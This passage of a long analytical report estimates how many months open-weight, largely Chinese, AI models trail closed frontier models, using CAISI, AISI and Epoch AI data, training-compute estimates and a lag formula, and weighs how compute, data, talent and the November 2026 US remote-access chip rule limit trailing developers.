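CAISI's two assessments do not establish that open models went from eight months behind to six between April and June, because the July assessment no longer reported the abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. On every test outside cyber that CAISI lists for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 looks better on cyber, where CAISI matches it with Opus 4.6, as AISI does on its short tasks. The two agencies, using different tests, thus both put it a little over four months behind. But on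 a test of building working attacks from known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CAISI's overall figures add to the confusion by comparing countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, so this lag differs from the one between open and closed models. However, the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, and the two lags are close.

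### Hosting and missing models

Anyone testing an open model has to run it or pay a hosting company to run it, and a poor setup can lower the scores. Hosts often store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, and may choose different settings. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented chips at the reduced precision that Z.ai seems to use, and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without it, the mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%, which could change the estimated gap between open and closed models by months when many models have similar scores.

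AISI accessed the open models through hosting companies and made no special effort to improve their performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The true lag would then be a little shorter than AISI measured. This can hardly explain the eight-month lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI hosted that model itself and matched DeepSeek's own result on the science questions.

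Missing models can make the lag look too short or too long. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that closed developers don't always release their most capable ones. If a company keeps a model to itself for months, open models trail what developers can build by more than they trail what customers can use. Epoch's May table also lacks a score for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in October 2025 Epoch said its estimate of the gap was probably too large because several new open models had no scores.

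### Whether the gap moves in cycles

The lag has varied widely around its average. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and Epoch rated it on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Open models took about fourteen months to match GPT-4, by Epoch's count. Each lag below is the time from the release of the first closed model that outscored the open model to the open model's own release, based on central scores from Epoch's tables.

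| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

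One reading is that closed developers pull ahead when they find a new method, and open developers then close most of the gap by learning it. R1 fits this pattern well because it arrived a month after o1, the first full version of OpenAI's reasoning model. Closed developers seem to have pulled ahead again in the second half of 2025. Between July and December, the best closed score rose by about six points, while the best open score rose by less than one.

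Four models are too few to establish a cycle, and each lag could be off by months, as the V3.2 example shows. But the lag has varied enough that a single measurement doesn't reliably predict the next year. The narrowing gap that AISI measured in mid-2026 could be a lasting change, or AISI may have measured it just after an open release and before open developers had tried to match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April.

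### The position in December 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model kept the base model of GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed every gain to further post-training. The results were good enough that Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asked whether they were real and how such a small model could match the leading public American ones. Its simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its job.

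Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, reports a longer lag than the four months AISI found for short tasks. In October, GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months in reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture, a quite different skill that few developers are likely to tune their models for.

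As of late November, Epoch's latest measurement of the lag in general ability was from May. Some press reports put the lag at up to nine months, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The closest measured values are CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and AISI's six to ten months for 2025.

The best-supported estimate is that open models trail closed ones by six to eight months in general ability, a little over four months on short hacking tasks, and about seven months or more on long attacks. These figures apply to the strongest open models, which need expensive servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed by up to a year.

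Matching April's jump in cyber ability is a harder test for open models than keeping to these average lags. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether they would pass it. If GLM-5.3, released in August, trailed by Epoch's six to seven months, it matched the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The wait for an open model as good as those two would already have lasted about six months when Epoch published its figure in October.

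## How much compute the trailing models used

Open developers stayed within months of the frontier while using far less training compute. Where estimates exist for both sides, the closed model usually took about ten times as much compute as an open model from the same period. At plausible rates of progress, having a tenth of the compute should put open developers eight to ten months behind. Epoch AI's headline lag of four months is much shorter, but the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as expected.

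### Epoch's estimates

Epoch AI estimates training compute for many of the models it scores and gives each entry a confidence label. These rows come from its data of May 2026:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129.1 |
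| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.8 |
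| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

DeepSeek's updated R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched its score with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and it scores higher than both.

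Other rows don't fit as well. xAI's Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scores 2.6 points lower. It also took about 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores only one point higher. Llama 3.1-405B used the most compute of any open model in the table, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it five months later with less than a tenth as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, says Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

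The estimates for open models are firmer, because their developers often publish the parameter and token counts that the 6ND formula needs. For closed models, Epoch AI often has only hints. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch estimated 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. For the larger Claude Opus 4, Epoch reasoned mostly from the likely scale of other models and gave a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, OpenAI used between 5 and 47 times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2.

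Epoch labels its entry for Kimi K2.6 "confident" although the entry has no compute figure, so its confidence labels may describe the whole entry rather than the compute estimate. The May data also has no compute figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. Any ratio between the training compute of open and closed models in 2026 is therefore an extrapolation from 2025.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

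For three of the leading open models of 2026, the 6ND formula gives a rough figure. These are calculations from published parameter and token counts, and they cover only pretraining:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | at least 28.5 trillion | at least 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 |

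Only DeepSeek V4 Pro has both its active parameter count and its training token count from its own developer, in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The GLM-5.2 figure is a minimum based on the token count of an earlier model. Z.ai's *GLM-5* gives 28.5 trillion tokens for the first model in the series, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) says that Z.ai developed GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.1. Any further pretraining between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 would raise the total. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which gives the 40 billion active parameters, lists the training data specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. The same minimum applies to GLM-5.3, which shares GLM-5.2's base model.

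Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the number of active parameters. The low end of the range assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than the 15.5 trillion tokens it reported a year earlier in *Kimi K2* (2025), and the high end assumes that it used as much as DeepSeek did. Early coverage gave a guess of 50 billion active parameters for K3, which would have halved both ends of the range.

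Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5 had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 4.4 × 10^24, the same as Epoch's estimate. For Kimi K2 the formula gives 3.0 × 10^24, but Epoch estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that followed four months later. The difference presumably comes from later training, which the formula leaves out, so the true totals for the three newer models are probably also higher than the table shows.

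These models are close to the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining compute is 3% below it. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to combine their skills. If that work took more than about 3% as much compute as pretraining, V4 Pro exceeds the threshold under the EU's counting method. Kimi K3 exceeds it if Moonshot trained the model on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Even at the high end, K3 used a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law.

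### The lag that a shortage predicts

A shortage of compute can be converted into an expected lag. Take the leaders' effective compute, meaning their training compute multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, and let it grow by a factor G every year. A trailing developer has R times less at any given time, and its own effective compute grows just as fast. It reaches the leaders' present level after L years, when its growth has made up for the shortage:

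G^L = R, so L = ln R / ln G

Suppose that the compute in leading training runs grows 5-fold a year and that better methods make each operation 3 times as productive each year. Then G is 15. If methods improve 6-fold a year, G is 30. These growth rates are assumptions, but they are not unusual. The rates that Gundlach and colleagues use for a large developer multiply to about 14. Barnett cites efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60, and the gains of 3 and 6 used here are near the bottom of that range.

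The tenfold shortage comes from Epoch AI's essay, which assumes that Chinese and open developers have about a tenth as much compute as the frontier companies. With R = 10, the formula gives a lag of 10 months if G is 15 and 8 months if G is 30.

The formula R = G^L also gives the effective shortage implied by a measured lag. Dividing ten by that effective shortage shows how much of the tenfold shortage something else must have covered.

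| Lag | Source of the lag | Implied shortage (G = 15 / 30) | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch's headline for open models | 2.5 / 3.1 | 4.1 / 3.2 |
| 6 months | Epoch's data, using central scores | 3.9 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 1.8 |
| 7 months | Average for Chinese models against American ones | 4.9 / 7.3 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1 / 9.7 | 1.6 / 1.0 |

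A four-month lag would suggest that open developers have about a third of the leading developers' compute, but they have only a tenth. Something else, whether copied methods, training on closed models' answers or skill, makes up for the remaining factor of three or four. The four-month figure, however, comes from Epoch's lenient rule for catching up. Central scores give a lag of six months, which leaves a factor of only about 2 or 2.5 to explain. With an eight-month lag and the faster growth rate, the compute gap accounts for the whole lag.

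The gap in points suggests a similar shortage. If a 15-fold increase in effective compute produces the frontier's yearly gain of 14 points, then a tenfold shortage should lower a model's score by about 12 points, or about 9.5 if G is 30 rather than 15. Epoch measured an average gap of 8. DeepSeek estimates a smaller gap for its own model. *DeepSeek-V4* puts it 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, which implies a 2- to 5.5-fold shortage of effective compute.

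### Assumptions that change the result

These numbers depend heavily on how fast methods improve. At 60-fold a year, the top of Barnett's range, G would be 300 and a tenfold shortage would put a developer less than five months behind. Open developers would then lag slightly more than their compute predicts, leaving nothing to attribute to copying. Estimates of this rate vary too much for the leftover factor of 3 or 4 to count as a measurement.

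The formula also assumes that trailing developers' effective compute grows as fast as the leaders'. Moonshot's models provide a rough test. Its pretraining compute grew by a factor of 3 to 7 between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later, using the range above. Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Multiplying the two gives 8-fold to 17-fold growth in effective compute. With leaders growing 15-fold, Moonshot kept up if the high estimate is right, but would fall nearly three months further behind every year if the low one is.

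Spending is a poor measure of training compute because it also covers experiments and serving customers. The tenfold figure comes from Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Anthropic therefore spent more than 20 times the average of the two, and a training gap of that size would predict a lag of at least 13 or 11 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Chinese companies can put a larger share of their compute into training because AI use took off later in China. If that share is twice as large as American companies', a tenfold gap in spending is only a fivefold gap in training compute, and the predicted lag falls to about 7 or 6 months, which is close to the measured lag.

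Company accounts also don't directly show what a model cost to train. To compare research spending with final training runs, Epoch AI had to match each company's spending to models released one quarter later and convert FLOP into dollars. Its essay reports that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A shortage of chips may therefore hold a developer back more by limiting its experiments than by shrinking its final run, and a table of training compute would not show this.

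The assumption that effective compute determines capability is the hardest to test. If it means raw compute, with every developer using the same methods, it is false, because Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5 and did not easily beat it. The assumption could still hold if xAI's methods were less efficient, but then "efficiency" just means any difference in capability that raw compute doesn't explain. For example, Alibaba raised Qwen3-235B's score from 139.7 to 145.8 in three months, while Epoch's estimate of its training compute stayed at 4.8 × 10^24.

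### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

Epoch AI observes in its essay that the lag of open models has stayed roughly constant. It guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap for Chinese companies hasn't changed much, and that this is why their capability gap hasn't either. We would expect this if compute is the limiting factor, because the formula gives a fixed lag when R is fixed.

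If trailing developers mainly copy, the lag is the time they need to work out the method behind a leading company's new ability, collect suitable data and train a model, perhaps six months. It would stay at six months whether the leaders had ten or thirty times as much compute, as long as the followers had enough to copy. A regulator who took away half of the followers' chips would lengthen the lag if compute is what limits them, but might barely affect it if they mainly copy. A chart of past scores would look the same in either case.

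Telling them apart requires a period when the compute gap changed. If compute is the limit, doubling R adds about three months to the lag when G is 15, and two and a half when G is 30. The essay finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capability gap has widened slightly too. Both findings are consistent with compute being the limit, but Epoch's measurements of the lag are so uncertain that even a doubling of the compute gap might not show up in them.

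DeepSeek's record in 2025 is more revealing because its compute hardly changed. The Decoder notes that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 were all built on the original V3 design. From V3 to V3.2, DeepSeek gained 13 points in eleven months with about a quarter more training compute. The frontier was rising at 14 points a year, so DeepSeek kept pace, and other improvements seem to have substituted for more compute.

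The timing complicates this. DeepSeek made 9 of the 13 points by May, when it was learning to build reasoning models, a method that OpenAI had just shown to work. In the six months from the updated R1 to V3.2 it gained only 4.3 points, while the frontier's trend would have added about 7. Better methods alone, with no growth in compute, predict a gain of 3 or 4 points over that period. In the first half of the year DeepSeek was catching up by adopting a new method, and in the second half it progressed about as fast as a developer short of compute should. (The uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, so this is a plausible reading and no more.)

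Moonshot seems to have concluded that compute is still a constraint. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in the report that open developers improved post-training quickly but stopped enlarging their base models at around a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen if this continues. Moonshot therefore built K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

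A month later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which by the estimates above took between a third and 70% of K3's pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with K3. That would count against Moonshot's view if Z.ai's post-training used little compute. If it took an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, Z.ai may have used as much compute as Moonshot, but with more of it in post-training, which 6ND does not include.

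## What holds trailing developers back

Developers need chips to pretrain models, test ideas, run reinforcement learning and serve customers. Trailing developers may also be short of researchers, data, money or knowledge of the leaders' methods. Compute is most likely to be the main constraint on them, but specialised data for post-training is also a strong candidate. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of spending figures from 2025 and early reports about a US rule that has only begun to cut off rented chips.

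### Compute for experiments, training and customers

A developer can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a model's structure or data will help. It trains small models with and without the change and checks whether the benefit survives as the models grow before starting a full-size run. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on developers with little compute, says AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Z.ai more than tenfold, and much of the extra spending therefore probably let it test more ideas.

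Suppose a leading developer has 10^26 FLOP to use in a year and puts a tenth of it into its final training run. If each experiment takes 1% as much compute as that run, the developer has enough left for 900 experiments. A rival with a tenth of the compute might put half of it into a final run half the size of the leader's. It would then have enough left for only 100 experiments, each again 1% of the size of its own final run. Comparing only the final runs would show a twofold gap and leave out the ninefold gap in the number of experiments.

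Reinforcement learning can hide a shortage in the same way. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, cites the consulting firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Post-training's share was about 5% in early 2024 and was projected to reach 55% by late 2026, with pretraining's share falling from 67% to 7%. If these estimates are roughly right, a trailing developer could match the leaders' pretraining and still be far behind in total training compute.

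Trailing developers also want larger final runs. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that Moonshot was planning a Kimi K4 significantly larger than K3 and looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. US export controls make these chips very hard to get, so Moonshot probably wouldn't seek them if it expected little from extra compute.

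Some of that demand comes from customers, however. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions days after it released K3 because it lacked the chips to serve them. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Huxiu commentary on China's search for chips, describes a similar shortage at larger companies. It says demand from services such as the chatbot Doubao, which has passed 200 million daily users, has taken chips away from training, slowed the release of flagship models and pushed up prices.

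More chips for serving customers wouldn't directly improve a model, but they would free other chips for training and bring in revenue. Developers of open models can partly avoid needing these chips because other companies can host the weights, but those companies then collect much of the revenue.

### Researchers, data and money

American companies pay researchers much more than Chinese companies do. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the American salary is roughly twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian puts Chinese salaries at about an eighth of American ones. Ho compares only junior staff, and American companies pay their most senior researchers very large sums, which may explain part of the disagreement.

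Higher pay helps a developer recruit researchers, but more researchers wouldn't necessarily close the gap. NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?* reports that Moonshot has roughly 300 employees. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Teams this small have built models within months of the frontier, so headcount is unlikely to be the main limit.

The shortage of chips also makes hiring harder. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. She points to pay, and also says that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas because they can't get enough compute. A company with more chips could therefore attract better researchers and make better use of those it already has.

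Skill probably matters more to developers that already have plenty of chips, as the apparent inefficiency of xAI's Grok 4 suggests. Meta hired many new people, but when Epoch AI published Ho's essay, Ho thought it was too early to judge the result. By November 2026, Meta's newest models were good enough for Moonshot to train on their outputs, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. The new staff may explain the improvement, although Meta was also buying many chips.

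Trailing developers seem to be at little disadvantage in pretraining data. Qian points out that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese and American developers therefore pretrain mostly on the same, largely Western internet. China's surveillance records and other state data would not help much, because they are raw material and recent gains have come increasingly from post-training.

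Post-training needs more specialised data, such as difficult problems with reliable answers, or simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks. Qian says China's industry for producing such data is at a very early stage compared with America's. More of this data might well close part of the gap. A developer can buy it, pay experts to write it or take it from a stronger model's answers, which is by far the cheapest option. But reinforcement learning on simulated tasks also takes a lot of compute, so a developer with better data would soon need more chips to use it.

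Electricity is the easiest constraint to rule out. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and Qian says cheap power helps it run less efficient chips. But power can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks, which she calls the binding constraint on the country's computing power. That doesn't establish that computing power is the binding constraint on China's AI.

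Money is harder to separate from compute because it normally buys compute. Moonshot doesn't look short of money, since NDTV says it is reportedly valued at $50 billion and plans to raise $3 billion by selling shares in early 2027. It also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, though it has reportedly scrapped the deal. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $150 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, ten times the highest estimate of K3's pretraining compute. Prices for newer chips differ, but either Moonshot planned to make K4 far larger than K3 or it wanted most of those chips for something other than the final pretraining run.

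As long as developers can rent chips freely, those short of money are also short of compute, and an investor can fix both problems. Once a government blocks the rentals, more money helps much less.

### Inventing methods and copying them

Better methods could in principle make up for fewer chips. Ho's test is whether an advantage helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot. A leader's advantage in effective compute is the ratio of the two developers' compute multiplied by the ratio of their efficiency:

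R = (C_leader / C_follower) × (E_leader / E_follower)

Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and both are equally efficient, so R is 10. If the follower discovers a method that doubles its efficiency, R falls to 5. If the follower then publishes the method and the leader adopts it, R goes back to 10.

The test concerns who can compete at the frontier. It can't be used to predict when a trailing developer will reach a particular dangerous ability, because a method that helps everyone equally lowers the compute needed for that ability without changing R. Ho's analysis is therefore relevant to the defender's first premise but hardly to the third.

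Trailing developers do invent useful methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must hold in memory as it processes text. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, which removes the need for a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. Scarcity may encourage such work. A developer with few chips has more to gain from saving compute, and a new method that fails wastes less on a small run than on a huge one.

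Moonshot and Z.ai, the two companies that Reuters' sources discuss, credit design for their recent gains. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, matches models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both companies have reason to prefer this explanation, since American developers accuse them of training on other companies' models. Even if the claims are true, a rival could adopt much of a published design.

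Ho doubts that invention favours the side with fewer chips. Testing whether a method still works in larger models takes compute. Some methods also save more compute as training runs grow, including the Transformer, the structure that nearly all language models use. And the most important inventions, such as the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had a lot of compute. This last point is only suggestive, because those companies also employed many of the best researchers.

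Copying should be quicker than inventing, because the leader has already shown what works. The strongest example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which several developers followed within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch speculates that o1 took ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek may have overcome a tenfold shortage in a few months. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If this is true, a developer with plenty of compute copied the method much faster than DeepSeek did.

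His second case is from biology. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's success at predicting protein shapes, a small academic team that knew the task was possible had built RoseTTAFold with little money and only a high-level description of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

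Ho still thinks copying can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A developer that learned a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend so much on experiments that copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the testing. Leaders copy too, since they can read everything DeepSeek publishes.

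Copying can go in both directions, as he points out, but it normally helps whoever is behind in methods, because a leader gains nothing from copying a method it already has. Copying can also only bring the follower's efficiency up to the leader's. In the formula, perfect copying makes the second ratio 1 and leaves R at 10, so it can't explain a lag shorter than a tenfold shortage predicts. If open models really are that close, training on closed models' answers is the obvious candidate for what else is helping them.

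Ho concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having ten times less compute, though he doesn't rule it out if someone finds another method as powerful as reasoning. That exception matters for a tiered regime because trailing developers may gain a dangerous ability as quickly as they gained reasoning models if it comes from a new method that needs little compute. If the ability requires an enormous training run, lack of compute may delay them for most of a year.

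He also expects leading companies to make increasing use of their own AI systems to speed up research. These companies can run more copies of better models than their competitors can, so the capability gap could grow even if the compute gap did not.

### The rental rule of November 2026

Changing the supply of chips and seeing how the lag changes would be a better test than comparing past spending. The US government has now begun to change the supply, but in a way that makes the effect on the lag hard to interpret.

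Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, reminded them that they also need one to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. This requirement predates the Biden administration's last chip rules (BIS, 2026). But the bureau used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

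Chinese developers have rented AI chips in data centres abroad. Huxiu reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives. They were taking it to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Companies later connected remotely from China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

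The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, if it knows the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The units combine a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and 12 million of them correspond to about 750 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), data centres working as a single pool count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

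The rule also covers chips that are already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts using them to supply Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers also need a licence when a customer uses the rented chips to train models for a Chinese company.

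Even so, at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could perform as many operations as DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining in about five months, or perhaps a year if the run were less efficient. Without a licence, a developer could therefore still rent enough compute for one slow pretraining run on the scale of early 2026. It couldn't rent enough in one place to also run the accompanying experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve customers, let alone to train a much larger model.

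Officials will consider each licence application "case by case", according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many licences they grant. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale observes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese developers' remote access, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Losing all remote access at the end of 2026 would cut China's AI compute by a quarter, by the think tank's estimate. A tenfold shortage would become about thirteenfold, which would add little more than a month to the expected lag if the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. This average is misleading because some developers rent far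 more of their compute than others, and the rented chips include some of the best available for training.

### Two reported delays

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, according to Reuters' anonymous sources. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the rental rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another source said Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. That person thought K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027, because the capacity available in China couldn't make up for the loss.

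GLM-5.5 did miss its date, but the rule can't explain much of the delay. The rule took effect on 19 November, and VOA describes official guidance of 1 December that gives operators who already supplied Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Z.ai was late before it had to give up any existing rental. If the source is right, the earlier delay is evidence for a shortage of training data. But the source said "partly", so ordinary problems with a model of roughly three trillion parameters, four times the size of GLM-5.4, may also have contributed.

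The Moonshot report is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas access, which hasn't happened, and the person who gave the estimate may be wrong about how quickly the company can adapt. The six-month baseline also depends on counting K2.5 as a separate release. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If K4 arrives in the middle of 2027, it will follow K3 by a year, just as K3 followed K2. Moonshot would then have lost an intermediate model in January 2027, or an earlier K4.

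If losing all its rented chips delayed Moonshot for a long time, that would show it needs them, but not that a lack of compute was holding it back before the rule. Adding chips and changing nothing else would be a more revealing test. That nearly happened in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review some chip exports to China, and the government approved some sales of Nvidia's H200. By November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them. There is no clear record of how many reached developers, so nobody can tell what difference the extra compute would have made.

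Executives who speak on the record also say that losing chips will hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Companies don't usually volunteer bad news to shareholders, so his statement deserves more weight than an anonymous forecast. Alibaba said only that the rule could affect some plans for data centres abroad. Before Epoch AI published Ho's essay in April, Tang Jie of Z.ai had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening.

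Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation should affect developers first, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. He expects limits on rented compute to have their main effect later, on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the two causes could be separated by timing, because the loss of data would show up first in Z.ai's and Moonshot's next updates, and the loss of chips in their next generation of models.

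The early evidence fits his account only in part. The safeguards took effect before the rental rule could, as he would expect. But Z.ai released its intermediate model, GLM-5.4, in November, while its flagship was delayed. This doesn't contradict his account, since a flagship needs post-training too, but it shows how hard it is to attribute a delay to one stage. The stages are also hard to separate because both need compute. If post-training now takes more than half of the leading companies' compute, a developer that loses its rented chips will have trouble with both.

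Comparing developers will be more informative than following any one of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If compute is the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than DeepSeek and Z.ai after February. If all four slow down about equally, the loss of closed models' answers is the better explanation. The comparison could still mislead if officials grant licences to some of the developers, or if Moonshot finds enough good data elsewhere. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has already begun training on the outputs of Google's and Meta's models.

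### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

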